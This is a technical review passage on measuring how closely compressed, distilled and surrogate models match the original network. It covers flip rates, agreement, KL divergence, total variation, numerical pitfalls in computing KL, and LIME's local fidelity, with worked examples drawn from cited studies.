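Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the top margin, the gap between the model's probabilities for its first and second choices. Compression shifts the probabilities slightly, so answers with small margins are more likely to change. Margins are smaller when the model is wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Quantizing it to 4 bits with bitsandbytes changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

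Per 1,000 questions, the original model gets about 632 right and 368 wrong. Compression changes about 32 of the right answers and 49 of the wrong ones. The published flip rate and accuracy change imply that about 24 of those 49 became right, well above the one in three expected by chance, plausibly because the right option is often the model's second choice when it narrowly picks a wrong one. In total, about 56 answers flip between right and wrong, but the net loss is only 8 right answers.

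This balance fails when the model is damaged enough. The 4-bit version of Command R+ lost 19 points on GSM8K, and 31.7% of its answers flipped. Where the balance holds, many of the flips are on questions where the original model gave its top answers nearly equal probability, so a small shift in probability can cause a flip. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning, which may or may not be followed by worse performance in use.

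They also argue that average loss hides differences in the same way, because a lower probability on one token can offset a higher one elsewhere. This does happen in real compressed models, but their illustration of it is flawed. They added random noise to the log-probabilities of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and report that perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, while the share of tokens in the text that were the model's top choice fell from 61% to 22%. After the noise, the probabilities no longer sum to 1, and rescaling them so that they do raises the expected loss, so loss would have detected this kind of noise. Perplexity could only stay constant if the calculation skipped the rescaling.

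### Larger comparisons in 2026

Rababah and colleagues compressed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to between 2 and 8 bits. They report that the models' behaviour usually shifted even when accuracy and perplexity held steady.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from published question-by-question results. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was 12%, about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The sample includes only results that other people chose to publish, so these rates may not be typical of compression in general.

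The problem gets worse when comparing two compressed models. Singh made 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ and AWQ, both of which use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. On 1,000 GSM8K questions, averaged over five such samples, their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, yet 9.1% of answers were right only with GPTQ and 8.5% only with AWQ. This was the most extreme of eight comparisons. In five of them, using a different text sample could change which method scored higher.

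Flips also determine how many questions it takes to show that two accuracies really are close. Singh uses a standard equivalence test, which requires a researcher to choose in advance the largest difference *m* that would still count as equal. If the true accuracies are identical and the flip rate is *p*, an 80% chance of passing the test at the usual 5% error level requires about

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,p}{m^2}$$

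questions. For the surrogate with 16% flips and a tolerance of two points, this is about 2,500 questions, so the 1,000 in the example would not be enough even though the measured accuracies are identical. Singh checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a tolerance in advance, and none released the question-by-question answers that a reader would need to count flips on the same tasks.

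The number of flips on written answers also depends on how the software extracts the final answer. Singh kept the model and its outputs fixed and changed only the extraction rule, and the GSM8K score went from 23% to 57%. If the two models' answers are extracted with different rules, some of the flips will come from the scoring.

### How well students copy their teachers

A compressed model starts from the original's own weights, but a distilled student usually starts from random ones and has to learn to imitate its teacher, so it can differ more from it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how much students differ from their teachers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, using image and text classifiers that are small by current standards. They trained the students only on the teacher's outputs, without true labels.

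In the simplest version, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy is possible in principle:

| Test | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |

The film reviews have only two possible labels, positive and negative, so whenever the student and teacher disagree, exactly one of them is right. The student corrects the teacher on about 7.3% of reviews and makes a new mistake on about 6.3%. The two models therefore disagree on about 13.6% of reviews, but the student's accuracy is only one point higher, so accuracy alone would make it look like a nearly perfect copy with a slight improvement.

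A student network can closely copy its teacher on easy problems. On handwritten digits, a small student reached over 99% agreement with its teacher when it had enough extra training images. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement with a single teacher stayed below 80% even after Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images.

Even these figures may overstate how much the student learned from its particular teacher, because accurate models agree anyway. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled a control student by the same procedure from a second, independently trained teacher, and measured how often the control agreed with the first teacher. If it agrees as often as the real student does, the agreement comes from both students being good at the task. On CIFAR-100, the controls' agreement rates were often nearly as high as the real students'. The same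 control would be useful for any surrogate that researchers have the resources to train twice.

Stanton and colleagues then looked for the reason that students copy so poorly. The experiments below used different networks and teachers, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Possible cause | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student is too small | Doubling its depth | 2 to 3 points more agreement |
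| The student sees too few kinds of image | Blending pairs of training images | 86% agreement, against 84.5% with standard cropping and flipping |
| The student reuses the teacher's training images | Distilling on new images | About 85% agreement at best |
| Training is too short | 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 | 83.3% agreement on the training images, against 79.0% |
| The two networks start from different weights | Giving the student the teacher's starting weights | 77.1% agreement, against 77.2% |

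The only change that made a large difference was starting the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's *final* weights. With at least 37.5% from the teacher, the student reached nearly 100% agreement on the training images. With 25% or less, it settled on a different and worse solution. Stanton and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimization, because a good copy exists but training does not find it.

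That seems right for the networks that failed to match their teachers even on the training images, but it can't be the full explanation. With standard cropping and flipping, larger students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images but agreed with them on at most 84.5% of test images. Adding more varied images raised agreement on the test set but made the teachers harder to match on the training images, a trade-off that Stanton and colleagues also point out.

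### Whether a closer copy is a better student

In the same experiments, the student that matched its teacher best was not always the most accurate. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the student could become more accurate than the teacher, but only by disagreeing with it. Adding synthetic images on CIFAR-100 raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks and therefore more accurate than the student, the same change raised both.

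Two studies from 2025 returned to the question and came to different conclusions. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found mostly weak correlations in language models. The two designs have little in common:

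| | Lanzillotta and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Same architecture as the teacher | Pretrained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, smaller than their teachers |
| What varied | How much of the teacher's training data the student saw | Student, teacher and distillation method |
| Fidelity | Agreement, minus that of a student trained on true labels | Agreement on final answers |
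| Performance | Accuracy gain over a student trained on true labels | Apparently the improvement after distillation |
| Correlation | Strong and positive | Mostly weak, sometimes negative |

Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation helps most when the student has little data. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training set, a student trained on labels reached 35% accuracy and a distilled one reached 61%. With the full training set, distillation added only about two points. The distilled students also agreed more with the teacher, and the gain in agreement accompanied the gain in accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that matching the teacher may cause the improvement.

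Some of this correlation follows from the limits on agreement. If the teacher's accuracy was about 74%, which is what the same network reached with all the labels, then a student with 35% accuracy can agree with it on at most 61% of images, and a student with 61% accuracy on at most 87%. When students start far below the teacher, almost anything that makes them more accurate will also make them agree with it more. A student distilled from an independent teacher, as in the control by Stanton and colleagues, would help to separate this effect from agreement gained by learning from the particular teacher. A student trained on labels doesn't provide that control here, because its accuracy differs too much from the distilled student's.

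Ramesh and colleagues calculated rank correlations between student performance and agreement on 14 reasoning tasks. On the eight commonsense tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was statistically significant. All six maths correlations were negative. In their summary, they describe the relationship in maths as insignificant, but their results include two significant negative correlations, −0.37 on SVAMP and −0.63 on MultiArith (both are sets of arithmetic word problems).

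They take this to suggest that effective students depart from their teachers. Student size could also explain it. Larger students improved much less on MultiArith, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between size and performance, presumably because they were already good at it. If larger students also agreed more with their teachers, that alone would make the correlation between agreement and improvement negative. But Ramesh and colleagues describe agreement as falling with student size, which would have the opposite effect, so it's hard to tell what caused the correlation of −0.63.

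The two studies are compatible. When a weak student is catching up with a much better teacher, its agreement with the teacher tends to rise with its accuracy. Once the student is nearly as accurate as the teacher, there is less reason to expect agreement and accuracy to move together.

### Disagreement between retrained models

Even a network retrained on the same task will usually give some answers that differ from the original's. Researchers call this disagreement "churn", and *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) traces work on it to Milani Fard and colleagues in 2016. Singh uses "churn" for correctness flips between any two models. "Negative flips" usually refers to answers that were right before an update and wrong after it.

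Churn, the rate at which two training runs of the same network disagree, is a natural baseline for judging a surrogate trained from random weights. If two runs of the original network disagree on 10% of inputs, a surrogate that disagrees with it on 11% is almost as close to it as a retrained network would be. Both may still be poor guides to this particular network. A surrogate that learns from the network's own outputs can in principle match it more closely than a retrained network does.

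Compressed models should be held to a stricter standard because they inherit the original's weights. The 8-bit GPTQ version of Llama 2 flipped only 0.26% of answers on MMLU. With so few flips, it helps to check how often the original disagrees with itself, since running the same model with different software or a different batch size can change some answers. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on shrinking models that make decisions in a single pass, Blagojevich and Sunderland measure this variation first and count only the flips beyond it as an effect of quantization.

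## Comparing probabilities: KL divergence and total variation

An agreement rate uses only each model's top answer, so the two models in the example of the train sentence count as a match despite their different probabilities. KL divergence and total variation (TV) compare the full sets of probabilities. If the original gives each possible answer *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the surrogate gives it *q*(*v*), the two scores are

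$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|$$

For the train sentence, the KL divergence is 0.082 nats and the total variation is 0.179. For language models, researchers usually compute the score at every token position of a fixed text and report the average.

Total variation is the total probability that moves from some answers to others when the surrogate replaces the original, and it runs from 0 to 1. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, report one minus total variation as the "expected acceptance rate", a term from speculative decoding, a technique for faster text generation. This is how often the two models would draw the same token if their random draws were coordinated to match as often as possible. Independent draws would match less often. For the train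 sentence, the expected acceptance rate is 82%.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so it is harder to interpret than total variation. It equals the surrogate's expected loss minus the original network's, with both measured on text sampled from the original network.

### The direction of KL

Swapping the two models changes KL but leaves total variation the same:

| Original | Surrogate | KL, original to surrogate | KL, surrogate to original | TV |
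|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.099 |

In the first row, the surrogate almost never gives an answer that the original gives 10% of the time. In the second, it gives an answer 10% of the time that the original almost never gives. The usual direction of KL divergence weights each log ratio by the original's probabilities, so it penalises the missing answer much more than the added one. This makes it suitable for checking whether the surrogate misses part of the network's behaviour. To avoid attributing behaviour to the network that only the surrogate has, it helps to also check the reverse direction or total variation.

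KL is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to anything the original might output. A decision tree that returns a single label does this on almost every input. Total variation stays finite in that case and equals one minus the probability the original gives the tree's label.

### Small changes that alter the answer and large ones that don't

Neither score determines whether the top answer changes on a particular input. Here are two cases with two possible answers:

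| Original | Surrogate | Top answer | KL (nats) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | Changes | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | Stays the same | 0.226 | 0.30 |

KL is about 280 times larger in the second case, but the decision changes only in the first. This is because the original's margin between its first and second choices is only 0.02 in the first case, compared with 0.80 in the second.

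The surrogate's decision can differ from the original's only if the total variation is at least half the margin between the original's top two answers. For another answer to overtake the original's first choice, the probability that the first choice loses and the probability that the other answer gains must add up to at least the margin. Neither amount can be larger than the total variation, which is all the probability that moves between answers. In the second case, the decision cannot change because the total variation is 0.30 and a change would need at least 0.40.

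Studies of compressed versions of BERT used to report only how much accuracy the compressed model preserved, in most cases. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) added "label loyalty", which is essentially the agreement rate, and "probability loyalty", which measures how close the compressed and original models' probabilities are. The paper gives no rule for converting one into the other.

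### Converting divergence into changed decisions

Beatriz Almeida Felicio looked for such a rule in the 2026 preprint *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. The main study used 802 altered copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included several kinds of quantization and pruning (deleting weights), removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. For each copy, Felicio measured KL, total variation and the rate of changed decisions on the same token positions, using five collections of text.

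On a given model and text, changed decisions grew roughly as the square root of KL. A small example helps to explain why. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which puts their logits 0.41 apart. The surrogate narrows that gap:

| Shift in the logit gap | TV | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| 0.4 | 0.099 | 0.0196 |

Doubling the shift doubles total variation but quadruples KL. At this position, the decision changes once the shift passes 0.41. A long text has many positions with different gaps. If the small gaps are evenly spread, doubling the shift closes about twice as many of them and so changes about twice as many decisions. The number of changed decisions is therefore roughly proportional to total variation and to the square root of KL.

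Under the square-root rule, halving KL removes only about 29% of the changed decisions, so an improvement looks larger in KL than in changed decisions. Felicio found this pattern in Gemma 3 models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit storage. The training cut KL to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its value under ordinary 4-bit rounding, but cut changed decisions only to between 0.55 and 0.77.

The rule held well up to about 0.25 nats. Above that, the square root increasingly underestimated the damage, and the rule failed entirely for 2-bit weights, where KL reached 8 to 18 nats and nearly every decision changed.

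The rate of changed decisions was roughly proportional to total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so an average total variation of 0.03 meant that about 3% of top tokens had changed. Estimating the rate from KL requires multiplying the square root of KL by a coefficient that ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of decisions had changed.

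No theorem guarantees that the ratio is near 1. In the simplest case, only two tokens compete, the gaps between them are evenly spread, and half the shifts push towards a tie while half push away from it. Under these assumptions, the average total variation exactly equals the rate of changed decisions, so the ratio is 1. In real text, large gaps are rarer than an even spread would imply, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two add total variation without changing the decision, which lowers it. These effects largely offset each other in the texts Felicio tested.

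As a check, Felicio added random noise to the original models' logits and calculated the resulting ratio, which was within about 4% of the measured ratio on average. The regularity therefore seems to depend on compression errors behaving like random noise. The preprint doesn't test distilled students or interpretable surrogates, whose errors may be more systematic. For example, a transcoder with no feature for some concept might shift the logits in the same direction whenever that concept comes up. Among the alterations Felicio did test, only removing layers departed significantly from the common curve relating KL to changed decisions, by about 5%. Anyone who has both models can avoid the conversion by counting changed decisions directly, which takes no more computation than KL.

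### Why averages on different texts don't compare

The conversion from KL to changed decisions varies so much mainly because researchers average KL over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose two texts have 100 positions each. KL is 0.01 nats at every position in the first text, while in the second it is 0.25 nats at four positions and zero at the other 96. Both texts average 0.01 nats, but the average of the square roots is 0.10 for the first and 0.02 for the second, so the second should have only about a fifth as many changed decisions.

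Real texts differ in the same way. In solutions to school maths problems, the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and a few positions account for most of the divergence. In ordinary prose, the uncertainty is more spread out. Felicio divided the average of the square roots by the square root of the average, which gives 1 for the first text above and 0.2 for the second. The measured ratios were 0.38 for the maths problems and 0.75 for ordinary prose.

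To find out how often this would mislead a reader, Felicio took all pairs of copies whose rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10% and checked which copy each score rated as closer to its original:

| Copies compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by TV |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

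KL still ranks about nine in ten pairs correctly in the last row. Many of those are presumably easy, such as an 8-bit copy against a 3-bit one, so the error rate for closely matched pairs is probably higher.

Helcig and colleagues report a pair of this kind. They measured two models that had been through the same compression method, QTIP, at 4 bits:

| Model | KL (nats) | One minus expected acceptance rate | Share of benchmark accuracy kept |
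|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.0172 | 0.048 | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.0244 | 0.046 | 99.9% |

By KL, the larger model moved 42% further from its original than the smaller one did. By total variation, it moved slightly less.

Taking the square root of KL at each token before averaging would also fix most of the problem, but researchers rarely do this in published reports. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each model from the midpoint of the two, doesn't help if researchers average it over tokens before converting it, because its conversion varied almost as much as KL's.

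An average total variation also sets a limit on how many decisions can have changed. By the margin rule, any changed position with a margin of at least *h* must have a total variation of at least *h*/2, and the average restricts how many such positions there can be. So

$$\text{rate of changed decisions}\ \le\ F(h)+\frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h}$$

where *F*(*h*) is the share of positions with a margin below *h*. If the average total variation is 0.01 and 5% of positions have margins below 0.2, at most 15% of decisions can have changed. The bound is valid but far too generous to serve as an estimate, since the usual ratio would predict about 1%. Felicio's copies reached a median of 16% of what it allows. There is no useful limit in the other direction. A surrogate can have a large total variation and no changed decisions if the original was confident everywhere.

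### Tests on code and on new models

Felicio wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on Python programs, a kind of text that the main study had not included. The ratio of changed decisions to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. KL did worse. The prediction that every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a common curve failed for all eight models, and one method missed the curve by 43%. (This was a harsh test, as only 38% of the model-and-text pairs in the main study would have passed it.)

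Pruning was the main cause of the mismatch between KL and the number of changed decisions. On code, deleting half the weights spread the divergence more evenly over tokens than other methods did, so more decisions changed at the same KL. KL is therefore not always reliable for comparing methods, even on the same text.

Some predictions about total variation also failed in a second test, which used three models from outside the main study. On code, the ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and to 0.987 for Granite, just below the floor of 0.99 that Felicio had set. When Felicio used one text to predict the rate of changed decisions on another, the three models' median errors were 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and 34% to 53% with KL.

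Helcig and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B until its expected acceptance rate was 99.0% on their calibration text, so its total variation from the original was about 0.01. On 15 other prompts, 1.9% of its top tokens differed from the original's, nearly twice what Felicio's ratio of 1.05 would predict. This doesn't contradict the ratio, because the texts were different, but it shows that an expected acceptance rate of 99% on one text doesn't guarantee 99% top-token agreement on another.

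### Whether KL predicts accuracy

People who compress models often use KL as a substitute for running benchmarks because it takes less compute. The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether this works.

Helcig and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models and tracked accuracy on reasoning, knowledge, maths, coding and retrieval tasks. Every model kept its original accuracy as long as KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Above that, maths and coding lost the most accuracy and retrieval the least. Accuracy at first falls roughly in proportion to KL, so they estimate how high a model's KL can go before it loses too much accuracy by measuring one compressed version of the model.

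That tolerance has to be set using the same model. In the QTIP comparison above, the smaller Llama lost about 1.2% of its accuracy per 0.01 nats of KL divergence, and the larger one lost about 0.04%. The larger model's KL divergence was well above 0.01 nats, but it lost almost no accuracy, so crossing the threshold doesn't mean a model is damaged.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether KL can be used to choose among published compressed versions of a model. The study scored 28 versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a coding model, on a range of benchmarks. Across all versions, higher KL correlated with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

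KL did not reliably predict how individual versions scored. Two 6-bit versions of Devstral from different publishers both had a KL of 0.0027, but their average scores were 71.1 and 69.7. The Qwen version with the lowest KL, 0.008, scored 72.4, while the best Qwen version scored 73.1 with a KL of 0.050.

KL also did poorly at picking the correct answer from two versions' responses. Nikolić and colleagues paired one Qwen version with each of five others and took the programming problems that only one of the two solved. The version with the lower KL on its response had solved the problem in only 42% to 49% of cases. Replacing KL with perplexity or the agreement rate didn't restore the ranking of near-original versions either.

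The null result is uncertain because the near-original groups contained only 17 and 16 versions, and the confidence interval for the Qwen correlation runs from −0.53 to 0.54. Nikolić and colleagues also set the boundary of each group at a KL below which the correlation was not significant, so finding no correlation within the groups is partly circular. They repeated the analysis on all versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and the correlations were still weak (−0.07 and −0.23). But selecting versions with nearly equal scores also makes any correlation harder to find. Some of the remaining differences in score may be benchmark noise, which no fidelity metric could predict.

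The two studies are compatible. If accuracy barely changes while KL is small, KL has little to rank in that range. KL can identify badly damaged copies, and Nikolić and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, but it is unreliable for picking the best of several good ones. The two studies' thresholds are not interchangeable, since Helcig and colleagues computed KL over only the ten most likely tokens and Nikolić and colleagues mainly used the full vocabulary.

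### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain the lack of a ranking by splitting correctness flips into two parts. On a benchmark with *N* questions, let *ℓ* be the number that only the compressed model gets right and *d* the number that only the original gets right. The volume is the total number of flips, *ℓ* + *d*, and the direction *f* is the share that are improvements, *ℓ*/(*ℓ* + *d*). The compressed model's accuracy is then

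$$\text{accuracy of the original}+\frac{(\ell+d)(2f-1)}{N}$$

In the earlier example with 80 gains and 80 losses in 1,000 questions, the volume is 160 and the direction is 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change. If the direction were 0.45, accuracy would fall by 1.6 points. The 4-bit Llama 2 model gained about 24 right answers and lost about 32 per 1,000 questions, so its direction was 0.43.

Among the near-original versions, KL increased with the volume, with rank correlations of 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlations with the direction were weak and not significant (−0.14 and −0.41). But across all versions, higher KL was associated with a worse direction, because heavily compressed models mostly lose right answers. This explains the strong overall correlation between KL and accuracy.

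Felicio gives an extreme example of the same problem. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL on maths problems, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same rate of changed decisions. The copy made with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, lost 33.3 points of accuracy. The copy made with Wanda, which also considers the size of the inputs each weight receives, gained 4.8 points. This is a single case with a small model, and both copies were well outside the range in which Helcig and colleagues found accuracy stable. Still, it rules out any general conversion from KL, or from the number of changed tokens, into accuracy.

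For a surrogate, the amount of change in the outputs matters more than the effect on accuracy, because a surrogate that corrects the original network's mistakes still fails to match it. KL's failure to predict accuracy is therefore a bigger problem for someone choosing a model to deploy than for someone using a surrogate to study the original.

### Truncated vocabularies

A modern vocabulary can have more than 150,000 tokens, so researchers often store probabilities for only the most likely ones at each position. Nikolić and colleagues calculate that the full set of probabilities for Qwen3.6 takes about 485 kilobytes per position, compared with 480 bytes for the top 60. The score can depend on how researchers handle the remaining tokens.

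As printed, the KL formula of Helcig and colleagues sums over only the original's ten most likely tokens. Suppose those tokens have a total probability of 0.98 in the original and 0.99 in the surrogate, and the proportions within the top ten and within the remaining tokens are the same in both networks. The true KL is then 0.004 nats, but the truncated sum is −0.010. An error of this size could easily change a conclusion about near-perfect copies, where the divergences that matter are small.

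For their truncated scores, Nikolić and colleagues rescale each model's stored probabilities to sum to 1. If one of the original's top tokens is missing from the surrogate's list, they substitute a fixed log-probability of −10. This keeps the score finite but makes it jump when a token drops off the surrogate's list. A token with a probability of 1% in the original then adds about 0.054 nats, even if it only narrowly missed the cut.

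Felicio keeps the original's top 64 tokens and combines all the others into one, which can only make the KL divergence look smaller. In a check against the full vocabulary, the true KL was typically 0.3% higher than the truncated one, but for one copy in twenty it was more than 11% higher.

### Rounded logits and negative KL

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, for example, it can only represent multiples of 0.125, so logits of 20.03 and 20.06 both become 20. When the top two logits become equal, an arbitrary rule decides which token comes first. In Felicio's data, this happened at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at up to 6.21% for some combinations of model and text. For copies very close to the original, ties can account for most of the changed decisions. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision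 removes most of the ties.

Rounding also affects KL itself, and software sometimes returns a negative value even though KL can never be negative. In the first worked case above, the two terms of the sum are +0.0204 and −0.0196, so KL is about 0.0008. Rounding each term to three decimal places gives 0.020 − 0.020, or zero. The closer the two models are, the more completely the terms cancel, and eventually the result is mostly rounding error.

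*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines negative KL values in PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use. The usual advice is to replace negative values with zero, which hides the visible errors but leaves every wrong positive value unchanged.

One experiment compared Qwen2.5-1.5B in a 16-bit format with two 8-bit copies. PyTorch's standard function underestimated the average KL by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other, and it returned negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. Under a different averaging setting, it returned exactly zero. Another PyTorch function returned infinity for almost every token, because about 38% of the probabilities were too small for the format and became zero.

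The probabilities had lost precision before they reached the KL function, so correcting that function alone was not enough. Yang and colleagues recommend computing KL directly from the two models' logits. Their version matched a high-precision reference on every token in this experiment.

These errors can also affect conclusions about how a network works. Some interpretability methods remove one connection at a time and use the resulting KL as a score of how much that connection matters. Even in 32-bit precision, the score was negative or off by more than 10% for 19%, 46% and 59% of connections in three experiments on GPT-2 models. The errors were mostly in very small scores, so the 1,000 highest-scoring connections stayed the same. But in a 16-bit format, only 38% of the top 1,000 were correct for GPT-2 medium.

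Variation between runs of the same model also sets a practical floor for a correctly computed KL. Yang and colleagues ran a model on a text in two ways, once in a single pass and once step by step, reusing stored results. In bfloat16, the true KL between the two runs was 0.0011 nats, larger than the divergence in the worked example where the decision changed.

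## Fidelity near one input and fidelity over all inputs

KL divergence can rank two copies differently depending on the texts over which researchers average it. The choice of inputs matters even more for a surrogate like LIME's, which only has to match the network near one input. For a network *f*, a surrogate *g* and a distribution of test inputs *N*, the expected squared difference is

$$F(f,g,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N}\left[(g(x')-f(x'))^2\right]$$

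This measures local fidelity if *N* is centred on one input *x*, and global fidelity if *N* is the distribution of all the data the network handles. Zero is a perfect match in both cases. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) calls the local version neighbourhood fidelity and distinguishes it from point fidelity, which tests only *x* itself.

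### At the input and around it

Suppose the network computes *x*², and we approximate it near *x* = 1 by its tangent there, 2*x* − 1. The tangent differs from the network by (*x* − 1)², so its mean squared error over inputs spread evenly within a distance *h* of 1 is *h*⁴/5. The straight line with the lowest mean squared error over the whole range from −1 to 3 is 2*x* + 1/3, which has the same slope as the tangent but is 4/3 higher.

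| Inputs tested | Error of 2*x* − 1 | Error of 2*x* + 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1 only | 0 | 1.78 |
| Within 0.1 of 1 | 0.00002 | 1.77 |
| Within 2 of 1 | 3.2 | 1.42 |

The tangent is nearly perfect close to the input and worse than the other line over the wider range.

An exact match at the input alone is easy to get. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, point out that a constant surrogate, which returns the network's output at *x* for every input, has perfect point fidelity. In the example this is the flat line at 1. Its error within 0.1 of the input is 0.013, more than 600 times the tangent's, and it gives no information about what affects the output. (A local replacement model's exact match on its own prompt is also a match at a single point.)

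Tangents can also mislead because a small, rapid ripple in the network's output can change their slope sharply. If the network computed *x*² + 0.01 sin(1000*x*), its output would always be within 0.01 of *x*², but the slope of its tangent could change by almost 20 when *x* changed by a few thousandths. In a 2019 paper, Plumb and colleagues give this as a reason to fit surrogates over a neighbourhood instead of taking the tangent.

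The same paper measured both kinds of fidelity for LIME and for MAPLE, a method from the 2018 paper that fits a linear model to the training points a random forest treats as similar to the input. The neighbourhood was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, on data scaled to a variance of 1. On the Communities dataset, which has 102 features, MAPLE's squared error was 0.16 at the input and 0.31 around it, while LIME's was 0.10 and 0.11. LIME's two errors were nearly equal on all seven regression datasets, which resembles the line 2*x* + 1/3 in the table. Most of LIME's error near the input seems to be an offset already present at the input.

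### How LIME fits and scores a surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit LIME's surrogate as follows:

1. Make thousands of altered versions of the input. For a text, LIME removes random words. For an image, it greys out random superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels.
2. Run the network on each altered version *z* and record the probability *f*(*z*) of the class to explain.
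3. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original input, using π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²). The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Select a small number of features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Then choose the coefficients of the linear surrogate *g* that minimise the weighted squared error, Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))².
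5. Show the user the coefficients.

The usual fidelity score is the surrogate's weighted R² against the network, where each altered input *z* has weight π(*z*). It is computed on the same altered inputs that LIME used to fit the surrogate, which makes it only slightly too high when there are thousands of them and about ten features. The larger problem is that the score covers only the kinds of change that LIME made to the input.

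Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, and LIME recovered over 90% of those features. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features that matter, but the test doesn't measure how closely the surrogate's outputs follow the network's.

These steps don't force the surrogate to match the network at the input itself. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) found that LIME systematically misses the network's output there. The paper compared LIME with linear surrogates that must match the network at that point. LIME sometimes had a lower average error over the neighbourhood, which the paper attributes to LIME not having to match at the input. The line 2*x* + 1/3 has a lower average error than the tangent over the wide range for the same reason.

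Their preferred score, relevance error, takes the inputs to which the surrogate assigns the same value as *x* and measures how far the network's outputs on them differ from its output on *x*. LIME consistently did worse than their own method on this score, but their method is designed to minimise it. They prove that for a surrogate with *k* features that matches the network at *x*, the relevance error is at most (1 + *e*<sup>−*c*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup> times the neighbourhood error, where a larger *c* means a tighter neighbourhood. With five features, the factor is 1.3 for *c* = 3 but 32 for *c* = 0, where the neighbourhood includes every possible input, so low neighbourhood error is a much weaker guarantee of low relevance error when the neighbourhood is wide.

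### How the settings determine the score

For tabular data, LIME draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever the input is (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*). Only the sample weights make the fit local. The kernel that sets these weights has a default width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of features.

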